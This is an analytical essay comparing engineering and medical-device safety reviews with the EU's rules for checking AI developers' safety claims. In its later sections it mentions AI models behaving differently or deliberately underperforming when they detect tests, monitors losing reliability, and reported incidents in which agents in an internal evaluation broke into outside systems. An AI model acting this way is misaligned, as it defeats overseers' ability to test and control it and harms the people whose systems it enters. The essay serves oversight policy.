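On 15 July 2022, people inside Titan heard a loud bang near the surface at the end of dive 80, by OceanGate's count. All five working acoustic sensors registered it, and the strain readings shifted afterwards. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated and that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately. The company misread the data and kept using Titan. Its director of engineering left early in 2023, and Rush did not replace him. On 18 June 2023, the hull imploded at 3,346 metres, killing Rush and the four other people on board.

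OceanGate therefore had usable evidence of damage for eleven months. An engineer from the University of Washington testified that such data could help staff judge, between dives, whether a hull was still fit for use, but that the monitoring system was not designed to predict a sudden collapse during a dive. A Boeing engineer told the U.S. Coast Guard that a hull could buckle without setting off the monitor. The NTSB later concluded that Titan's hull had buckled, though the Coast Guard thought the debris was evidence that a glued joint at the front had failed. Nobody knows what the display showed on the last dive, because investigators could not recover the data.

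OceanGate's other reassuring figures were also weak evidence of safety. Its website promised a detailed, quantified risk assessment for every dive. The final dive scored 35 out of 100, close to the average of 36 for dives to the Titanic, but investigators could not reproduce the score or find out what it meant. Passengers signed a waiver stating that the vessel had made just under 90 dives, but 49 of those were made with an earlier hull that OceanGate had scrapped after it cracked. The replacement hull had made 35 dives, 13 of which reached the depth of the Titanic.

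Thirteen safe dives rule out only failure rates above about 21% per dive, at 95% confidence. Even that assumes every dive carries the same risk. Repeated pressure can weaken carbon fibre, so a long record of safe dives may mean that a hull is nearer the end of its life.

Dozens of people in the industry saw the danger in advance and signed a letter in 2018 urging OceanGate to follow classification rules. Will Kohnen, chairman of the group behind the letter, said they were afraid that without certification the company "might be missing something" (Fortune, 2023). Their professional society never formally sent the letter, but Rush received a copy and told one signatory that classification was too expensive.

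A classification certificate cannot guarantee careful operation, as OceanGate argued, but that was no reason to go without one. An outside inspector could have asked why three sensors were silent or how Rush had set the thresholds. OceanGate could avoid such questions because most of the relevant guidance was voluntary and Titan operated in international waters and was not registered in any country.

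### The 737 MAX and its flight-control software

Boeing's 737 MAX, unlike Titan, went through official certification. It was a new version of an airliner that had been in service since the 1960s. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without an instruction from the pilot. AVweb's *Review Panel* describes MCAS as "designed to mimic control feel", which makes it sound like a refinement that helps a new aircraft handle as pilots expect.

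The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design in 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had wrongly indicated a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and that MCAS had responded by pushing the nose down.

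The FAA then asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Reuters quotes its conclusion that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". No single evaluation had started from the function's effect on the whole aircraft and worked down to its parts.

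The FAA's (2021) review of the aircraft identified two safety issues with MCAS. The system relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, and it could reset and issue its command again. Together, these features meant that one faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots had corrected it. A reviewer who considered each feature separately could have missed this, because a pilot could correct a single unwanted push, and repeating the command might have seemed sensible if the nose was still too high.

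Boeing's reliance on a familiar aircraft was reasonable in itself. Pilots and engineers know an established design well, and they can use that experience on a new version that handles like the old one. The weakness was treating a change as small because the rest of the aircraft was familiar. To judge the size of the change, someone had to work out what MCAS could do when it received wrong information and pilots were dealing with several warnings at once. The panel criticised some of Boeing's design assumptions, and a month earlier the NTSB had called for better flight testing of such systems.

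The FAA had the power to refuse approval of the Boeing 737 Max but knew too little about the design to use that power well. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that a panel found the agency had assigned too few specialists to the new design, and that they did not know enough about MCAS, a flight-control function. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing was partly responsible because it had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS.

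The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Delegating makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers know their design better than a visiting inspector can. But the panel found signs that these employees had faced "undue pressures", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel still wanted to improve the existing certification system rather than replace it.

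AI regulators could end up in a similar position if developers send them separate safety cases for a model's training, its monitor and its sandbox. Feakins and colleagues criticise this kind of division.

### The frozen wall at Fukushima

The 2011 tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Groundwater then flowed from nearby hills into the damaged buildings and became contaminated, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had to pump it out and store it. One proposed remedy was to freeze the soil around the buildings into a wall. Engineers had long used this method to keep water out of tunnels while they dug.

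For its frozen wall at Fukushima, TEPCO could point to experience with pipes, brine and frozen earth, but not with a barrier of this size in this place. The wall was to be 1.5 kilometres long and 30 metres deep, and IEEE Spectrum's *Startup Time for Fukushima's Frozen Wall. Here’s Why it Should Work* reports that builders drilled 1,571 holes for it, roughly one for every metre. It would also have to stay frozen for years, around buildings too radioactive for ordinary construction work. Japan's nuclear regulator examined the plan in 2014 and worried that part of the ground might sink.

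The wall cost 34.5 billion yen (about $324 million) in public money, according to VOA. The government ordered it on the proposal of one of its committees. Pollution Solutions' *TEPCO to use frozen contaminated soil to stop groundwater leakage* says the wall was expected to protect against leaks better than stone walls. That argument is about performance and does not show that the funding depended on the method's novelty, even though the project was new in scale and duration.

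TEPCO began freezing the soil in March 2016. By August, experts advising the regulator saw "little or no success", according to Power Magazine's *Reports*. In June, wells near the buildings still collected 321 tons of groundwater a day, only 31 tons less than in May. The experts were judging the wall early, since TEPCO had said the whole process would take months. It went on to freeze the wall in phases.

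By March 2018, TEPCO credited the wall with roughly halving the water that collected in the buildings, to 95 tons a day from the nearly 200 it said would collect without it, according to Newser. An expert panel agreed that the wall helped but wanted more done about rainwater, because heavy rain still caused sharp increases. The weather made the results hard to compare. China Daily reports an average of only 83 tons a day in January 2018, a dry month.

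The results look better over a longer period. In the financial year 2015, before the main measures took effect, the plant produced about 490 cubic metres of contaminated water a day. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) reports that this dropped to about 130 in 2021 and 90 in 2022, although 2022 was drier than usual. It attributes the drop to several measures together, including the wall, the wells, paving and roof repairs.

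It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the wall. The wells began operating about six months before the freezing started, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes their effects. TEPCO's figure of nearly 200 tons cannot be checked directly either, because once the wall was in place, nobody could measure what the inflow would have been without it. If we accept that figure, the wall reduced the inflow by about 100 tons a day, or roughly a quarter of the total reduction since 2015.

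At Fukushima, people had good evidence about the whole system and weaker evidence about one part of it, the frozen wall. AI developers usually have good evidence about a part and weaker evidence about the whole. Evidence about the whole is more useful to residents near the plant, because the total amount of contaminated water matters more to them than which measure reduced it. Evidence about the wall itself matters more to a government deciding whether to pay for another one.

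The wall did not completely isolate the buildings from groundwater, which had been the original aim. This failure was fairly safe because TEPCO could see the inflow every day and had other ways to reduce it. A wall that let in twice as much water as planned meant more pumping and more storage tanks. Operators of a submersible have no such chance to adjust if its hull is weaker than planned.

### Fuelling a rocket with astronauts aboard

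SpaceX wanted astronauts to board its Falcon 9 rocket before it loaded the propellant, a procedure known as load-and-go. The company uses very cold, dense propellants that warm up if they sit in the tanks, so it fuels the rocket shortly before launch. NASA, which was paying SpaceX to carry its astronauts, had traditionally kept everyone away during fuelling and let only a few essential people approach once the fuelled rocket was stable.

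In December 2015, Thomas Stafford, a former astronaut who chaired an advisory committee on the International Space Station, wrote to NASA objecting to SpaceX's plan to fuel its rocket with astronauts on board. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why NASA says it doesn't like the SpaceX fueling process* reports his argument that the plan went against decades of launch policy, and SpaceX's reply that its process exposed fewer people to the rocket's hazards, and for less time. Both sides had a point, because ground staff could leave before the propellant arrived, but the astronauts would be on board during a phase that earlier crews had avoided.

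On 1 September 2016, a Falcon 9 exploded during preparations for an uncrewed launch, destroying the rocket and a $200 million satellite. Fortune (2016) reports that SpaceX traced the fire to a pressurised helium container that burst in the upper stage, probably because of a fuelling problem. SpaceX promised extra controls where necessary and pointed out that its crew capsule would have an escape system to carry it away from a failing rocket. SpaceX had tested an escape from the launch pad in 2015.

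These assurances resemble the correction and layers claims, and NASA did not accept them on their own. SpaceX redesigned the helium containers, and NASA began testing how they behaved in extreme cold. In January 2018, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel again urged a full assessment of the hazards. By May the panel considered load-and-go a "viable option", as long as SpaceX and NASA identified and put in place verifiable controls for every credible cause of an accident, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Provisionally Approves SpaceX “Load-and-Go” for Crew Flights*. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had called the issue "somewhat overblown" a week earlier.

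In August 2018, NASA provisionally approved SpaceX's "load-and-go" procedure, in which the rocket is fueled with astronauts aboard. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA is almost ready to let SpaceX fuel rockets while astronauts* (2018) lists the conditions, which included five demonstrations of the crew-loading procedure. NASA would assess the remaining risk and decide whether to certify the system only after these demonstrations. Spaceflight Now's *NASA signs off on SpaceX’s “load-and-go” procedure for crew launches* reports that NASA engineers would keep following SpaceX's countdowns in the meantime. NASA astronauts first launched under the load-and-go procedure in May 2020.

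Five demonstrations prove little by themselves, because even if all five succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 45% at 95% confidence. NASA's case was stronger because it also had a probable explanation for the explosion, a redesigned part and tests aimed at the suspected cause. Meanwhile, SpaceX was fuelling rockets for satellites and cargo, so NASA could watch much of the procedure in real use without putting a crew at risk.

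NASA had an interest in saying yes, because it needed SpaceX and Boeing to end its dependence on Russian spacecraft. But its advisers could object in public, its engineers could check the company's answers, and it could keep its astronauts off the rocket.

Six months after the provisional approval, OceanGate cited SpaceX as a company that relied on experienced insiders rather than outsiders to validate its innovations. Outsiders spent more than two years examining SpaceX's plan to have astronauts aboard during fuelling, though OceanGate's description may fit much of the company's daily work.

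### Why the outcomes differed

Experienced people objected to both load-and-go and Titan, but their objections differed in what they could achieve. Stafford's concern became a set of questions that SpaceX had to answer before NASA would let a crew fly. Titan's critics turned out to be right about the danger, but they had no power to require answers, and OceanGate fired some of the employees who shared their concerns. The presence of a warning therefore does not explain why some of the four techniques ended better than others. Neither does novelty alone, since all four were new in some important respect.

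A reviewer that can refuse approval also has to understand what it is reviewing. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not understand what MCAS could do. NASA knew how SpaceX's procedure worked and about a relevant failure, and it paid for tests that addressed that failure. An AI regulator that can block a release but sees only a summary of test scores would be closer to the FAA's position.

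The companies also differed in whether they could learn about the whole system before a failure could kill someone. SpaceX could fuel rockets without astronauts, and TEPCO could measure water every day. OceanGate could have tested a full-size hull to destruction, as it had done with models, but it would have had to pay for another hull. AI developers can protect outsiders during training, as OpenAI now does by using stored web pages, but they have no exact equivalent of launching a rocket without a crew.

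It also helps to decide in advance what result would count as failure. NASA stated what SpaceX had to demonstrate, although it left the final assessment of risk to judgement. At OceanGate, the person who wanted the dives to go ahead also chose the warning levels and could ignore them. This is why it matters that OpenAI has not said at what level of monitorability it would stop relying on its monitors.

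AI developers can reasonably object that careful review is slow. Almost three years passed between Stafford's letter and NASA's provisional approval, and OceanGate was right that classification can take years. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time, so a review that long might finish after the model it examined was retired. But the rocket was also changing during NASA's review, and the reviewers focused on the part of the procedure that put people in danger. A regulator could similarly examine how a developer detects and stops dangerous behaviour, then ask for new tests whenever a new model changes how that works. This would be faster than repeating the whole review for each model, but it works only if the regulator can tell which changes matter.

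### What four cases cannot establish

Accident inquiries are poor evidence of how common a problem is, because they usually begin with a failure. Suppose 90% of companies building new kinds of vehicle decline outside review, and review makes no difference to safety. Investigators would still find that about 90% of the wrecks came from companies that had declined it. To learn whether review helps, we would need to know how many companies declined it and had no accident, but inquiries rarely examine those companies.

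Hindsight also makes warnings, such as the bang on dive 80, look clearer than they were before the implosion. OceanGate routinely dismissed noises after surfacing as Titan docking with its platform, and many of them may have been harmless. A fair judgement would compare how often such noises preceded damage with how often they did not. The shift in the strain readings is stronger evidence, because anyone who compared the readings from before and after the bang could have seen it.

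In 2019, four years before the accident, OceanGate's first director of engineering refused to approve an expedition to the Titanic after a crack appeared in the earlier hull. He told Rush that the hull was no longer usable and lost his job soon afterwards. Later testing confirmed his judgement, and OceanGate scrapped the hull.

The four cases were also chosen because they fit the claims that AI developers make, so their two fatal outcomes don't show how often such claims end badly. SpaceX's success is limited evidence too, because a procedure with a 1% chance of disaster per use has about a 61% chance of surviving its first 50 uses. NASA's process looks sound because of how it handled the evidence, and it would have been just as sound if an unlucky failure had followed.

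Unlike the systems in the four cases, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, which makes testing harder. Seawater presses on a hull in the same way whether or not engineers are watching, and TEPCO's choice of measurements does not change how frozen soil behaves. A developer that copied NASA's approach, with a known failure, a redesigned part and a series of demonstrations, would still have to show that the model had not behaved well only because it recognised the demonstrations as tests.

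## Approval by similarity to something already accepted

Medical device records give a better idea than accident inquiries of how often a way of justifying safety fails. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most new devices onto the market because they resemble older ones, and researchers can check which ones were later recalled. In 2025, the European Commission published a narrower rule of the same kind for AI models.

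### How the FDA clears a device by comparison

Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as toothbrushes, Class II moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps, and Class III high-risk ones. Class III devices are supposed to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Most other devices that need a review before sale use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. Shapiro defends this route in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* and says 98% of reviewed devices go through it.

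The maker first names a predicate, an older device that is legally on the market, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology is also the same, the FDA can find the two "substantially equivalent" and clear the new one for sale. If the technology differs, the new device does not qualify if the differences raise a different kind of question about safety or effectiveness. Otherwise, according to DiMe's *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart*, reviewers decide whether the maker's test methods are acceptable and whether the data demonstrate equivalence.

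A company that replaces the buttons on an infusion pump with a touchscreen can argue that the safety question has not changed, because staff still need to know whether the pump delivers the dose they set. The company can answer this with bench tests. If the new pump also chose the dose, reviewers would have to ask whether it chose well, which nobody needed to ask about the old pump.

The FDA says it usually decides within 90 days, does not inspect the factory beforehand and lets the maker start selling as soon as the device is cleared. Makers often need no clinical trial. The agency's draft guidance *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data* lists four situations in which it may want clinical data: the new device has different medical uses from the predicate (the existing device it is compared with), it uses different technology, other tests cannot show whether the two are equivalent,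 or someone has found a new or increased risk in the predicate.

Clearance means that the FDA considers a device at least as safe and effective as its predicate. This is less reassuring when little is known about the predicate's own safety and effectiveness.

### A hip implant assembled from accepted features

In some artificial hips, the ball attached to the thigh bone and the cup set into the pelvis both have metal surfaces. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) investigated one of these, DePuy's ASR XL, in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study.

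DePuy could use the 510(k) route for a high-risk implant because the 1976 law temporarily let Class III devices use it. In 1990, Congress told the FDA to schedule an end to this exception, but in December 2012 it still covered 19 types of device. The hip case therefore partly reflects the FDA's delay in applying its stricter rule to these devices.

The FDA found the implant equivalent to earlier devices based on three features: its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball. Each resembled a feature of an earlier device, though the ball was larger. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), no earlier device had combined all three. The researchers called this use of different devices for different features a "split predicate". The evidence covered the parts but not their combination, as it does when AI developers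 argue that a technique is made of known parts.

Ardaugh and her colleagues traced the ASR XL back through its predicates, and their predicates in turn, across 95 devices and more than five decades to three metal hips that surgeons had used before 1976. Makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

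In September 2008, two months after the FDA cleared the ASR XL, Australia's joint registry reported that it also had a high rate of repeat surgery. The registry for England and Wales later put the rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010. A recall does little for patients who already have the implant, and UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) quotes Redberg's warning that these hips can release chromium into the blood and that further operations can leave patients disabled.

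A trial could probably have detected the problem. At the rates in the British registry, 300 patients with the ASR XL would need about 39 repeat operations within five years, while 300 patients with an average hip would need fewer than ten. The trial might not have had to delay a useful product for the full five years, since the researchers note that the difference was already visible in the Australian data after nine months. A registry can find such a fault without delaying approval, but only after surgeons have put the device into many people.

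Long chains of comparison also occur among surgical meshes. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the public evidence for 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were older than the 1976 law, and the FDA's database had no summary for six others. The makers of the remaining three claimed to have done bench tests but gave no details and presented no clinical data. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but surgeons and patients could not have checked this.

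### Recalled devices and their descendants

In January 2023, the medical journal *JAMA* published two studies of whether devices are more likely to have problems when the predicates they cite have had problems. The FDA numbers its recall classes in the opposite order from its device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind and indicates a high probability of injury or death.

Everhart and colleagues examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. RAPS (2023) reports that 4,007 of them (about 11%) later had a Class I or Class II recall. *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say* (FDAnews) reports a 14% higher relative risk of recall for devices whose predicates had ongoing recalls. According to MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled. Given the 11% average, these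 increases imply recall rates of about 13% and 21%.

Kadakia and colleagues looked up the predicates of 156 devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) reports that 44.1% had used predicates with Class I recalls of their own. MedTech Dive puts the number at 56, which is 44.1% of 127, so the researchers presumably identified predicates for only 127 of the devices. According to FDAnews, many of the predicates' faults were known and unresolved at the time.

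The studies imply different upper limits on the share of recalls that a ban on recalled predicates could prevent. In the Everhart study, only 6.1% of the recalled devices had cited a predicate with a recall, so a ban would have prevented at most that share. In the Kadakia study, the upper limit was about 44% for the most serious recalls. The limits probably differ because Everhart's team counted recalls that were still under way, while Kadakia's looked only at the most serious ones and at a predicate's whole history of Class I recalls.

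### Whether the predicate is to blame

Kadakia told Medical Xpress (*Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices, study finds*, 2023) that using unsafe devices as a basis for approval "increases future risks to patient safety". The figures don't establish that the practice causes the added risk, because they would look much the same if some kinds of device were simply more dangerous than others.

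Devices that cite recalled predicates could be recalled more often than others even if no fault ever passed from a predicate to its descendant and the choice of predicate had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that makers produce equal numbers of simple and complex devices, that they recall 1% of the simple ones and 20% of the complex ones, and that each device cites a predicate of its own kind. A recalled predicate is then very likely to be complex, and so is the device that cites it. About 19% of devices with recalled predicates would be recalled themselves, compared with about 9.5% of the others.

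The two recalls can also be linked by the manufacturer rather than the design. If a company with poor quality control cites its own earlier product, production faults may cause both recalls. Everhart's team also found that devices citing older predicates had fewer recalls. This may be because people have had time to find an older design's faults, or because manufacturers cite old predicates mainly for simple products.

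Raw recall counts can give a misleading comparison of the two approval routes. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices and found that 97% of those recalled had come through the 510(k) route, which handles nearly all devices. Over the same period, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the risk of recall of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the risk of a high-risk recall. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, so they fail more often despite clinical trials and stricter review.

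An earlier count has the same problem. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 71% of 113 recalls of the most serious kind between 2005 and 2009 involved devices with 510(k) clearance. That is well below the 510(k) route's share of all reviewed devices, although critics have used such figures against the route.

The hip case provides better evidence of cause than any of these totals because investigators could trace particular design features from one device to another, but it can't show how often this happens. To measure the effect of citing a recalled predicate, researchers would need to compare devices that cited one with devices of the same type, from makers with similar records, that did not.

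### The dispute over keeping the route

In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) route. It concluded that comparing a new device with older ones generally cannot show that the new one is safe and effective, because nobody had systematically assessed the earliest devices in the chain of comparisons. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg made the same objection in 2013.

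The FDA kept the route but agreed with critics about one flaw. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept a predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market. He wanted to close this loophole, which let a faulty device serve as a predicate if its maker had withdrawn it voluntarily, as DePuy had.

Defenders such as Shapiro think the comparison is the right approach for most devices. A trial of every slightly altered syringe or scanner would be expensive, teach doctors little and make patients wait longer for improvements. The FDA also doesn't accept resemblance alone, since it can demand data whenever the technology differs.

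The low share of recalled devices supports this defence to some extent. About 89% of the devices in Everhart's study had no Class I or Class II recall, and Class I recalls, the most serious kind, are much rarer. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 197 of 3,194 devices (6.2%), and Class I recalls for only 11. But a recall happens only after someone notices a fault and traces it to the device. Joint registries made the ASR XL's failures visible, and a fault in a product without a registry could harm patients for years before it appeared in recall figures. An overall recall rate also hides differences in severity, because a faulty thermometer and a faulty heart valve each count as one.

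Stricter review before sale would not remove the need to monitor devices afterwards. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval and found that most characteristics of the devices and their trials were not significantly associated with later recalls. With so few devices, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

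### Medical devices that contain AI

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach American hospitals by being judged similar to a device already accepted, called the predicate. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that 78% of the 1,357 cleared devices are for radiology, and argues that gaps in the evidence for a predicate carry over to later devices cleared by comparison with it. A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan may closely resemble its predicate in purpose and design but have been trained on data from different patients, so it may fail on patients for whom the predicate works.

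*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices (4.8%) were recalled, a median of 1.2 years after the FDA's decision. The makers had reported clinical performance studies for only 13 of the 43. That number alone does not show that missing studies make recalls more likely, since many devices without recalls may lack them too.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) compared devices at one point in time to examine whether recalls were associated with missing clinical validation or with a publicly traded manufacturer. A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with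 a higher risk of recall.

A clinical study could plausibly catch faults before release, but careless companies may both skip the study and write worse software. Companies listed on a stock market may sell to more hospitals, which gives a fault more chances to appear, but the listing itself can't cause the fault. These recall studies are a good reason for regulators to ask for clinical evidence, but they can't show how many recalls that evidence would prevent.

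### Europe's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the code's signatories. The safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a developer skip some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

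The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for lighter treatment on harmful manipulation but not on large-scale cyberattacks. Developers must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with the developer finding the risks acceptable and sending a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. Under the code, developers are presumed to have this knowledge of their own models, but for anyone else's they need all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers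 that training produces). There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

For the new model, the developer has to establish three things:

- it does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant up-to-date benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk
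- it knows of no difference, for instance in design, behaviour, available tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

It must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

If a model qualifies for a systemic risk, its developer can release it without an independent external evaluation of that risk. After release, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk further or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer also doesn't have to update the report every six months.

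The developer still has to assess the risks, run its own evaluations, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a full report justifying its use of the exemption, so the public loses more information than the regulator does.

The drafters give their reasons in the code's opening principles, where they write that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined. Evaluators are scarce, and the code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most evaluations, so repeating their work on a weaker model could take time from a more dangerous one. The chairs of the drafting groups said in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had written the chapter for about 5 to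 15 companies and worried that the law's threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

Critics had feared that developers would exempt themselves too easily. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, thought an intermediate draft had considerably weakened the code's safeguards, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to avoid external assessment.

### How the two rules compare

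| | US 510(k) route | EU "similarly safe or safer" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which justifies its decision to the AI Office |
| What counts as similar | Same intended use, and technology that is the same or raises no different safety questions | No new risk scenario, no meaningfully higher test scores and no known difference that materially raises risk |
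| Acceptable reference | A legally marketed device, including one from before 1976 | A model from before July 2025 or one with a full assessment, which the developer knows in detail |
| Chains of comparison | Allowed | Apparently limited to one step |
| Faulty reference | Remains valid unless the FDA or a court removes it | Loses its status, and the developer has six months to respond |
| What the company avoids | Often a clinical trial | External evaluation and some reporting |

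The EU rule is stricter about added capability than the 510(k) route, which lets a device do more than its predicate as long as it raises no different kind of safety question. A model that scores meaningfully higher than its reference usually doesn't count as similar under the EU rule. Developers' comparisons of a new flagship with its weaker predecessor would therefore seldom qualify, however well the new model behaved.

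Low scores are not always reassuring, because a model can deliberately underperform when it detects a test. The code requires developers to minimise this risk in their evaluations, but they may not succeed. Also, only known differences that make a model riskier rule out the exemption. Outside evaluators are among the people most likely to discover an unknown difference, but a developer that claims the exemption doesn't have to invite them. The exemption therefore increases reliance on the developer's own tests while reducing the number of people who check them.

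Chains of comparison allow small changes to accumulate. If each device failed 2% more often than its predicate, a difference that a review could easily miss, the fiftieth descendant would fail about 2.7 times as often as the original. The EU text seems to prevent such chains, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemption has skipped part of it. But the text does not explicitly bar exempted models as references, so a developer might argue that its exempted model had completed everything required of it.

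Both rules also accept old products that nobody assessed under the new system, namely devices on sale before 1976 in the American case and models on the market before July 2025 in the European case. The European exception is less dangerous for now, since those models are weaker than current ones and a new model can't score much higher than its reference. But it still treats a lack of evidence against an old model as sufficient, even if outsiders never looked for any.

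The EU rule may also permit something like a split predicate. Because each risk has its own comparison, a developer could apparently compare a model with one reference model for cyberattacks and another for manipulation. A new model that hacks as well as the first and persuades as well as the second might pass both comparisons. But a criminal could use the two abilities together to trick an employee into revealing a password and then break into the company's network. The developer should catch this when it looks for new risk scenarios, but the AI Office could also ask for a single reference model or a test of the combined abilities.

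The rules differ most when a reference turns out to be faulty. DePuy's voluntary recall did not stop other makers from citing its hip, whereas an AI model loses its reference status once there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. A developer that relied on that model then has six months to find another reference or complete the duties it skipped. During that time, people can keep using the developer's model even though its main justification has failed. A serious incident involving a similar model can also require the developer to update its risk report sooner, but the developer initially judges whether the incident undermines its case, and the AI Office can challenge that judgement.

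## How regulators and outside reviewers check AI developers' claims

The EU's AI Office needs access to a developer's evidence and the expertise to find flaws in it before it can challenge a claim that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it had the power to refuse but not enough access or expertise. By late 2026, the people checking AI developers ranged from European officials who could impose fines to private testers who saw only what a company agreed to show them.

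### What Europe's AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models through the AI Office. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Office's main powers as demanding documents, running its own evaluations of a model and requesting corrective measures. The law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

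Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one sent to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and the other sent to developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models in use. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test a model itself. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

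OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

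The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI has not said publicly how hard to monitor a model would have to be before the company stopped relying on its monitors, but the Office can ask OpenAI for this information.

The Office may not have power over internal testing, where the worst failures began. Lawyers told reporters that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Office's reach, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation of a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Lawmakers had a sensible reason for the exemption, since researchers could hardly experiment if every unfinished model needed the same paperwork as a product. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test stops being exempt when an agent reaches other people's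 computers, even if the developer never intended it to.

Even where the law clearly applies, developers make many of the choices that determine whether they comply. Martino Lena points out that they decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Suppose two developers each report no failures, one after 100 independent trials and the other after 1,000. The first has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, and the second that it is probably below 0.3%. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would let the Office compare them without telling companies which to make. This would expose weak tests, but someone would still have to decide which were too weak.

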